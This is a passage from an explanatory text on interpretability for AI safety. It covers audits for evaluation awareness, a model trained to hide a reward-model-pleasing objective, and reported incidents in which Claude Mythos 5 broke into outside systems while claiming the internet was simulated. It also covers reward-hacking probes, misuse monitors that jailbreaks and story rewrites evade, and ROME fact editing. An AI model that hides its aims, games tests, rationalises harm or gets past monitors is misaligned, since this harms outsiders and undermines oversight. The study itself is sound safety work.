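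The percentages are not probabilities that the model suspects a test. If each token independently had a 0.6% chance of producing a matching explanation, 50 tokens would give a rate of 26% (1 − 0.994⁵⁰), and 100 tokens would give 45%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's output did, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the few words where the model mentioned a test.

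### Does the suspicion change what the model does?

An auditor also needs to know whether the model would behave worse if its activations did not represent the situation as a test. Finding that representation shows only that it can be decoded, so the auditor has to remove it and check whether the model's behavior gets worse.

Anthropic had tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That model behaved well in the company's tests but often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Researchers found directions in its activations that represented being in a test and suppressed them while the tests ran. Harmful behaviour became somewhat more common in some of the tests but remained rarer than in earlier Claude models. Some of the good behaviour therefore seemed to depend on recognising the test, though apparently not most of it. Neel Nanda pointed out in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic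 Interpretability* (2025) that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

The Opus 4.6 auditors used a similar technique. They subtracted the model's activations on a control prompt from those on a matched prompt stating that the model was being tested, then steered against the difference on nine alignment tests. On six of the tests, the model had shown almost no awareness of being tested before steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the awareness that the NLA detected and the awareness that the model put into words.

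The NLA can reveal a suspicion that nobody thought to look for, and steering can then test whether it affects the model's behaviour. Neither method proves that the suspicion is gone. A model that behaves well under steering may be safe, or it may still recognise the test in some way that the vector doesn't capture. If the model behaves badly, researchers still need to compare the result with the effect of a random vector. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and noted that evaluation awareness could weaken the report's alignment assessment.

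### Looking for an aim that somebody planted

With a real model, auditors never learn what they missed. Marks and colleagues (2025) got around this by training a model with a hidden objective and challenging other people to find it.

Their model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of its training data described an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, whether or not this helped the user.

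Four teams looked for the objective without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained the model. The three that found it had access to the model's internals and training data, and used SAEs, searches of the data and cleverly designed conversations. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This shows that access helps, but not how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams could also search documents that described the biases.

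Later work by Bricken and colleagues made this problem clearer. They replaced the human teams with AI agents, which succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the Oxford documents but failed with one trained on other data. The first SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for the incriminating documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their NLA and SAE on general text without those documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it did not know about the original game. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew about the biases of reward models as a documented phenomenon, not just notice chocolate in odd recipes.

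| What the agent could use | What the researchers found |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation and an NLA, no training data | Some runs succeeded, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved |
| All training data | Adding an NLA raised the success rate |
| Only the part of the data with the Oxford documents | Searching worked well and an NLA gave no benefit |
| An SAE, with any of these | No reliable improvement |

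In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA explanations that linked this to known biases of reward models. But agents without training data succeeded in only about 12–15% of runs. The NLA mainly helped them connect a bias they had already noticed to its cause, and didn't help them find more of the individual biases.

The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but never the idea connecting them. Auditors of a new model would not know in advance which layer to use, and in this case they would have missed the main finding if they had chosen the later one.

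### Reading the record of a real incident

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examined cases in which Claude models harmed outsiders by breaking into their systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were meant to be simulations, and the models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

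In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements as accurate reports of what the model believed. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

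Much of the evidence for this change came from the model's behaviour. When the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. The investigators also reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload, adding evidence that the internet was real. It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

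The internal evidence supported the same conclusion, but more weakly. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA text indicated that the environment was real, even though the surrounding reasoning did not. In one of these explanations, the agent had just confirmed that "a real Stripe Checkout page loaded" (Stripe is an online payment service). The model might have represented the page as real, or "real" might only mean that the page had loaded properly. A second tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. It found signs of words like "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

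The investigators also looked for signs that the models were rationalising when they answered questions about their actions. In 103 of Mythos 5's 2,430 answers (4%), the NLA repeatedly gave descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the NLA may have just described the text, because the model was writing an argument that the environment was simulated.

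Anthropic compared answers from an unreleased research model that had broken into other systems. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the model answered that it would not in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of these it carried on with its task anyway. The NLA output showed signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This is the right comparison to make, but the second group may have been very small. If it consisted of the other 15 answers, it would show no signs about half the time even if its underlying rate were also 10 in 210.

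Anthropic describes its internal results as inconclusive on their own. It most trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is reasonable for now, but this incident shows why a company would want an alternative. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read the chain of thought, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Internal evidence would be most valuable in this situation. NLAs are too slow to provide it continuously, since they write about 500 tokens for each activation, so monitoring live traffic requires faster tools.

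### Finding a bad sign and ruling out a hidden aim

Anthropic also admits that its audits before release did not warn of misalignment this severe, even though the audits of some models used NLAs. Finding a problem is much easier than showing that there isn't one, so this is less of a contradiction than it might seem.

An auditor can show that a model has a hidden aim by finding one faithful feature that reveals it and running enough checks to trust that feature, even without understanding the rest of the model. Ruling out a hidden aim requires examining every place where an aim could be represented, in every situation where it might become active. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained even at the one layer it reads, and a hidden aim could be represented in that unexplained part.

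If an audit detects a hidden aim with probability d when there is one, and raises a false alarm with probability f when there isn't, an alarm multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by d/f, while a clean result multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f). Suppose d is 15%, roughly the success rate in the auditing game without training data, and f is 1%. If the auditor initially puts the chance of a hidden aim at 10%, an alarm raises it to 63%, but a clean result only lowers it to 8.7%. For a clean result to lower it to 1%, the audit would have to catch 91% of hidden aims.

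Repeating the audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because runs that use the same NLA share its blind spots. With an independent 15% chance of success each, 20 runs would find the aim 96% of the time, but if the NLA reads the wrong layer, they may all fail. Success on a planted aim also may not carry over to one that arose by accident, because nobody knows whether accidental aims are as easy to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that some information in a model, such as the trigger of an implanted backdoor, may be impossible to verbalise.

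Nanda made the general case in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), partly in response to Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability. He had once accepted the argument that a deceptive system could fake its outputs far more easily than its internal states, but he now thought it held interpretability to a lower standard than other methods. Researchers know that behavioural tests can fail, but tools for reading internals also make errors and miss things, and researchers have no clear way to tell how much they miss. He therefore doubted that current lines of research, including interpretability, would produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems.

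One answer to Nanda is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they could explain 99.9% of the model, they could discard the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Nanda replied that a reconstruction can carry information that its labels don't describe. NLAs have the same problem, since the AR can rebuild an activation from a text that is partly false. A model running on the reconstructions could therefore behave in ways that a reader of the explanations wouldn't expect.

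His conclusion is more favourable to interpretability than the title of his post suggests. He wants it as one layer of defence among several, and told the podcast 80,000 Hours that "we need a portfolio of different things" to be more confident that systems are safe. Combining methods is most useful when they fail for different reasons. A model whose training rewarded friendly answers may give them about its own aims too, but its activations might reveal something else because nobody trained them to look good. If an NLA's output contains a made-up suspicion, changing the prompt or searching the training data may expose the mistake, as the checks in the Opus 4.6 audit could have done.

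This matters for companies' public claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind was "very unlikely" in the models it covered. The argument drew on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, how the company trained the models covered, and its alignment assessment. The report also listed the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than Anthropic believed.

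METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR relied only on the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing. The disagreement is about whether the auditors had ruled out misalignment, which is harder than finding it.

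Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should have the same access as employees during development, because tests of the finished model come too late for some risks and evaluation awareness makes the results harder to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks auditing itself may be premature. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so companies don't yet make claims an auditor could cleanly verify.

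Internal evidence could help settle a dispute from October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Repeating the exercise would not resolve the disagreement, since the models would behave well under either explanation. Suppressing their internal representation of being in a test might show which is right. If they then misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, and a random vector of the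 same size had no such effect, it would be hard to attribute their earlier good behaviour to better training.

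## Detecting harmful requests: sparse autoencoders against simple probes

NLAs are too slow to check every user request to a model. A probe needs far less computation, because the model computes the activations anyway and the probe only has to turn them into a score. Companies want such monitors to catch people who ask for help with cyberattacks, for example. The monitor has to predict reliably in use which requests are harmful, but it doesn't have to show how the model handles them.

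Researchers at Google DeepMind chose this task to test whether SAEs were worth the work they had put into them. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). The researchers reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with the hardest safety problems, they should already do something useful that simpler methods could not.

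### A task that should have suited SAEs

The team compared probes on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers modified some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text.

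The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. They tested the probes under distribution shift on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks. For example, probes trained on harmless word-counting tasks had to classify a request to repeat a dangerous-looking text in capitals as harmless.

The researchers expected SAEs to do well here. An ordinary linear probe can weight every number in the activation vector h, so it can pick up accidental differences between the two collections. A probe that uses only a few SAE features is less able to do this. If one of those features represented harmful intent, the probe should also work on new prompts.

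The ordinary probe outperformed the SAE probes. It separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly on familiar data, and on unfamiliar data it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A probe on the single best SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on between five and 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap with the ordinary probe.

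The SAE did help check the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for telling the collections apart seemed to respond to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions and the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers removed such differences before running the comparison, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's success. Without the clean-up, the probe would presumably have learned to detect question marks. However, an SAE may not be necessary for this. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found similar flaws by looking at the texts to which an ordinary probe gave the highest scores.

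Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the methods on many more datasets. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, so they could still be useful alongside ordinary probes even if they did worse on average. The researchers tested this by adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes, and found no consistent improvement in the set's overall performance.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse. They trained their classifier on each feature's highest value in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered. Smith and colleagues gained little from this method, perhaps because Gemma collects the relevant information at the end of the user's message.

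### How an SAE can lose what a probe needs

An SAE's reconstruction ĥ is never perfect, and the usual measure of error weights all directions in activation space equally. If the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests accounts for 1% of the variance in h, an SAE could lose that direction entirely and still explain 99% of the variance.

To measure how much information their SAEs lost, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of h. The probe's score was lower than the original probe's by about 0.002 on new prompts of the familiar kind and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A drop of 0.048 means that if the original probe misranked one pair of prompts in 1,000, the new one misranked about one in 20. The reconstruction apparently kept enough information to separate the familiar prompts but lost some of the information that also helps with unfamiliar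 ones.

Even when an SAE preserves the information needed to detect harmful requests, it may not represent that information in a single feature. Feature splitting occurs when an SAE has several narrow features, such as "request about drugs" and "request about weapons", where a researcher wanted one broad feature. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature exists but stays inactive on some of the inputs its label describes.

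The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1, standing for "harmful" and "computer virus", and suppose that every request about viruses is harmful. A virus request then has the activation u + v, while other harmful requests have the activation u. Two dictionaries can rebuild both exactly:

| Dictionary | Features active on a virus request | Penalty ‖z‖₁ |
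| --- | --- | --- |
| u and v | Both, at strength 1 | 2 |
| u and (u + v)/√2 | Only the second, at strength √2 | 1.41 |

Training moves toward the second dictionary because its penalty is smaller. Feature u still looks like a "harmful request" feature because the examples that activate it most are all harmful, but it no longer activates on virus requests. A monitor that uses only this feature will miss every virus request. Adding the other feature fixes this, but the probe can learn to use it only if its training data include virus requests.

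This could explain why one feature was not enough for the DeepMind task and why 20 features worked much better on familiar prompts than on unfamiliar ones, but Smith and colleagues did not establish the cause. They also suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may represent accidental differences between datasets as neatly as real signs of harm. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe.

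Another problem Barez and colleagues list is that SAE features can differ between training runs. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points may divide them up differently. A feature that a monitor relies on may therefore have no counterpart in the next SAE. This also makes it harder to believe that either SAE's features are the model's own units.

Readable features are weak evidence too, because a high interpretability score doesn't show that the network learned anything. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Automated tests rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. This may be because text has a structure of its own. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word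 and its label will be accurate. A feature for harmful intent would be more surprising in a random network.

Artificial data allow a more direct check, because researchers know which features they put in. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Kantamneni and Engels similarly warn in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features than artificial ones, but years of progress on reconstruction could have brought little progress on finding features.

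### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags about 1,000 of them.

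The monitor is therefore right in 99 of about 1,099 alerts, or 9%. In general, if p is the share of harmful requests, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

share of alerts that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Catching the last harmful request would barely change the share of the monitor's flags that are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 harmless requests.

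The ranking score that Smith and colleagues used can hide this problem. A detector that ranks one harmless request in 1,000 above every harmful one, and makes no other mistakes, would score 0.999. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful request would also flag that 0.1% of harmless ones, so if harmful requests are equally rare here, at most about 9% of its alerts would be correct. Smith and colleagues' linear probe may have made less damaging mistakes, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

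A figure of 9% may be acceptable if each alert only triggers a closer look, but a company that blocked every flagged request would turn away ten innocent users for each attacker.

### A million tokens of ordinary code

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) brought this work much closer to real use in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's commercial model. These requests are hard to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The team left SAE probes out of the main comparison, so the results show how well ordinary probes perform but not how SAE probes would have performed.

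The researchers set each probe's alarm threshold to minimise a weighted average of its errors. A false alarm on everyday traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. These weights reflect how rare attacks are. The researchers tested the probes on several kinds of prompt, including some of around a million tokens made up mostly of public computer code.

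| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

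The first probe failed because it averages scores across all tokens. If it gives each of the 500 tokens in an attack a score of 10, and each of 900,000 tokens of code a score of −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for the code alone. An attacker could exploit this simply by pasting in some large files.

Looking for the most suspicious passage solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because each passage gives the probe another chance to make a mistake. If a harmless prompt had 900,000 passages, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of raising a false alarm, the probe would wrongly flag it 59% of the time. The second probe in the table, which takes the highest value of a running average, flagged more than an eighth of the ordinary long prompts.

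The selected probe scores ten tokens at a time, using learned weights to decide how much each token counts, and takes the highest score. The team trained it only on shorter prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

A linear probe was nearly perfect in a 2025 test but missed 99% of long attacks in 2026, in work by overlapping teams at the same company. The earlier test included unfamiliar prompts, but the researchers had left out jailbreaks with too many tokens because they slowed the experiments down. Good performance under one distribution shift is weak evidence of good performance under another.

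The base-rate calculation also gives a worse result with these numbers. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 short attacks in a million requests and flag about 7,000 harmless ones, so only 1.3% of its alerts would be correct. That figure is probably too low for Gemini's traffic as a whole, because the harmless short prompts in this test were all about coding, and coding requests resemble hacking requests more than recipe requests do.

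Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model reads only the prompts for which the probe's score is inconclusive. In their tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Another version beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The earlier example had 99 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. A second checker that keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones would leave 89 and 50, so 64% of the remaining alerts would be right. The gain shrinks if the checker often makes the same mistakes as the probe.

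The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask a language model directly. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found this reasonable when computing costs don't matter, but found that probes could do substantially better with enough training data. In the Gemini tests, Flash had the lowest overall error of any single detector, so the main reason to use probes there is their lower cost.

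None of the detectors performed well against determined attackers. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as part of a story and used another model to check that the answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts and Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages. Google has nevertheless drawn on this research to put misuse probes into the public version of Gemini. A monitor that needs little compute and catches most plain attacks is useful as long as nobody treats it as a complete defence.

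### Single neurons as detectors

Training a probe takes labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of misuse. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether a model's own neurons could detect misuse in such cases. A Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output, without further training.

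These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore a sensible stopgap until someone has collected those examples. The finding also fits the DeepMind result, since training on thousands of labelled prompts gives a classifier a large advantage over a method that relies on finding an existing feature. The researchers also used neurons to steer models.

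Neurons look more promising for auditing, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model (one given additional training) with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had deliberately given the finetuned models hidden behaviours, including backdoors, and the comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours, in some cases from the parameters alone. As in the auditing game, success on planted behaviours may not carry over to accidental ones. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the finetuning.

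They also examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. A test that only asked the model questions could miss this, because the model would give wrong answers whether the knowledge was hidden or removed. An auditor checking for hidden knowledge needs to know what the neurons do in the model, which a detector of harmful text does not have to explain.

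### When a correlate is enough

A monitor can work well by detecting information that accompanies harmful requests, even if the model doesn't use that information, like the probe on b in the model with two numbers inside. The correlation only has to hold on the traffic being monitored. Proving that the model uses the information would not reduce the false alarm rate.

A probe that relies on a correlate can pass every test drawn from the same source as its training data. If Smith and colleagues had not noticed the question marks, their probe might have learned that questions are harmless, and it would still have scored well on held-out prompts from HarmBench and Alpaca. Kramár and colleagues give "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", a question about breaking into a database, as an example of an attack. A monitor that relied on question marks could let it through and flag a harmless instruction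 to summarise an email. Testing on a few harmful questions would expose the mistake, but testing on more prompts from the same two collections would not.

The same caution applies to monitoring the model instead of the user. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating. The signal is enough to trigger an alarm, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that models "know" they are cheating. If developers also penalised the model whenever the probe triggered an alarm, training could favour kinds of cheating that the probe doesn't detect.

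Attackers put similar pressure on a monitor of user requests, because they can keep rewording a request until the correlate it relies on disappears but the harm remains. A feature the model must use to produce the harmful answer should be harder to evade, since hiding it would also spoil the answer. But "harmful intent" may not be such a feature, because a model can write code that breaks into a server without representing why the user wants it. The same code is useful to a criminal and to a company testing its own defences.

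## Changing a stored fact: does knowing where it is help?

A monitor can rely on a correlate because the monitor doesn't change the model. To correct a fact, engineers have to change the model in a way that alters its output. Retraining a large model to update one fact is expensive, and finetuning it on the new fact can damage other knowledge. If a model stores a fact in one place, engineers might be able to edit it there without changing anything else.

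In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) worked with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used causal tracing to locate facts in the model and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to change them. They intended ROME for studying how models store knowledge, but other researchers soon developed it into a family of practical editing methods.

### Tracing the Space Needle

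Causal tracing is activation patching in which the corrupted run is made by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in. The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%, and adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.1%. Researchers then restore the original activations at one position and layer at a time and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

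Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

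### Writing "Paris" into one layer

An MLP layer has two matrices. The first produces a list of neuron activations, k, and the second, W, turns them into the layer's output, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory. The key k identifies the subject, and the value v is what the layer adds to the model's representation of it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they:

1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 different random openings, and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name. This gives the key k\*.
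2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
3. Replace W with Ŵ, where

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the layer now outputs the new value for the Space Needle. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which neurons tend to be active together and how strongly. The update has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one structure to identify which layer somebody has edited, which could help detect tampering.

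The formula also shows what happens to other subjects. For a subject with key k, the layer's output changes by s(v\* − Wk\*), where

s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

For the Space Needle itself, s is 1. Suppose there are only two neurons, k\* is (1, 1) and another building has the key (1, 0). Without C, s would be 0.5 for the other building, which would get half of the edit. If the first neuron is active for many subjects, C might have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and s would then be 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Including C therefore makes the edit depend more on what is distinctive about the Space Needle.

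To test ROME, Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts with paraphrases and neighbouring facts. If an edit moves the Space Needle to another city, a neighbouring fact would be the location of another Seattle landmark, which should not change. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these facts, with each edit made separately.

| Method | New answer beats old one | Same, on paraphrases | Neighbours still right |
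| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he invented the first vaccine, but it still wrote that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in astronomy, as it had before. However, these scores only measure whether the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle", not whether it writes "Paris" in a complete answer.

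### Edits that work in the wrong layer

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer. Edits carried over to paraphrases best at around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the facts were stored, but they were comparing averages over many facts. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact that traces strongly to a layer should also be easier to edit there.

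Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers, and how far ROME raised the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, where people normally edit GPT-J, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts were traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits at layer 6 still changed them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

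The first of these results is less surprising than it looks because ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The finding is convincing mainly because it held when Hase and colleagues scored edits on paraphrases and neighbours instead, and when they changed the model, the dataset, the editing method and the way of locating facts.

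They also tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps more with erasing it, or with making the model more confident of it, than with inserting a false one. Tracing hardly helped with either. It helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing. Even there, it explained only about 3% more of the variation in results, and always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

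An edit can succeed in a layer that the model did not rely on because every layer adds its output to the same running total. Suppose "Seattle" leads "Paris" by 6 logits, with layers 3, 8 and 17 contributing 2 each and layer 12 contributing nothing. ROME can still edit layer 12. Its search for v\* can use any output that makes the model answer "Paris", and might find one that adds 10 to the score for "Paris". "Paris" then leads by 4, although layers 3, 8 and 17 still contribute 2 each to the score for "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest this kind of overriding as the explanation, which they summarise as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The example is simplified, because real layers interact and their effects on the scores don't simply add up.

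Defenders of causal tracing can reasonably reply that Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well, so tracing shouldn't be expected to pick the best layer for each fact. Tracing did draw attention to MLP layers and to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues accept this, and think tracing shows where information flows during normal use, which is a different question from where to intervene.

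ROME's generality is useful, but it makes a successful edit poor evidence of where the model stored the fact. The formula guarantees that Ŵk\* = v\* in whichever layer one applies it, whether or not that layer had anything to do with the fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that ROME starts from the observation that any linear transformation can act as a memory of keys and values. The paper applies the method to several parts of Mamba, a model with a different architecture.

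People often skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which uses ROME to edit a model's moral judgements, takes the default layer from a software toolkit. The usual default for GPT-J came from averaged tracing results, so tracing may have replaced a one-time test of each layer. The idea of keys and values is probably the more lasting contribution. Orgad and colleagues count editing methods built on it among the interpretability work with demonstrated uses, although they describe targeted fixes of this kind as "not yet fully practical".

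### What an edit leaves unchanged

Meng and colleagues report that ROME edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged. This fits the formula, because the second sentence starts from "Seattle", which has a different key. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may therefore still name it as Seattle's most famous landmark, which a person who learned the same fact would not do.

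Similarly, the paraphrases in CounterFact always keep the subject's exact name, so high scores on them don't show how the model would complete a prompt about "the observation tower built for the 1962 World's Fair". If the key for that phrase only half matched k\* (s = 0.5), the edit in the earlier example would add 5 to the score for "Paris" instead of 10, and "Seattle" would score 1 higher than "Paris".

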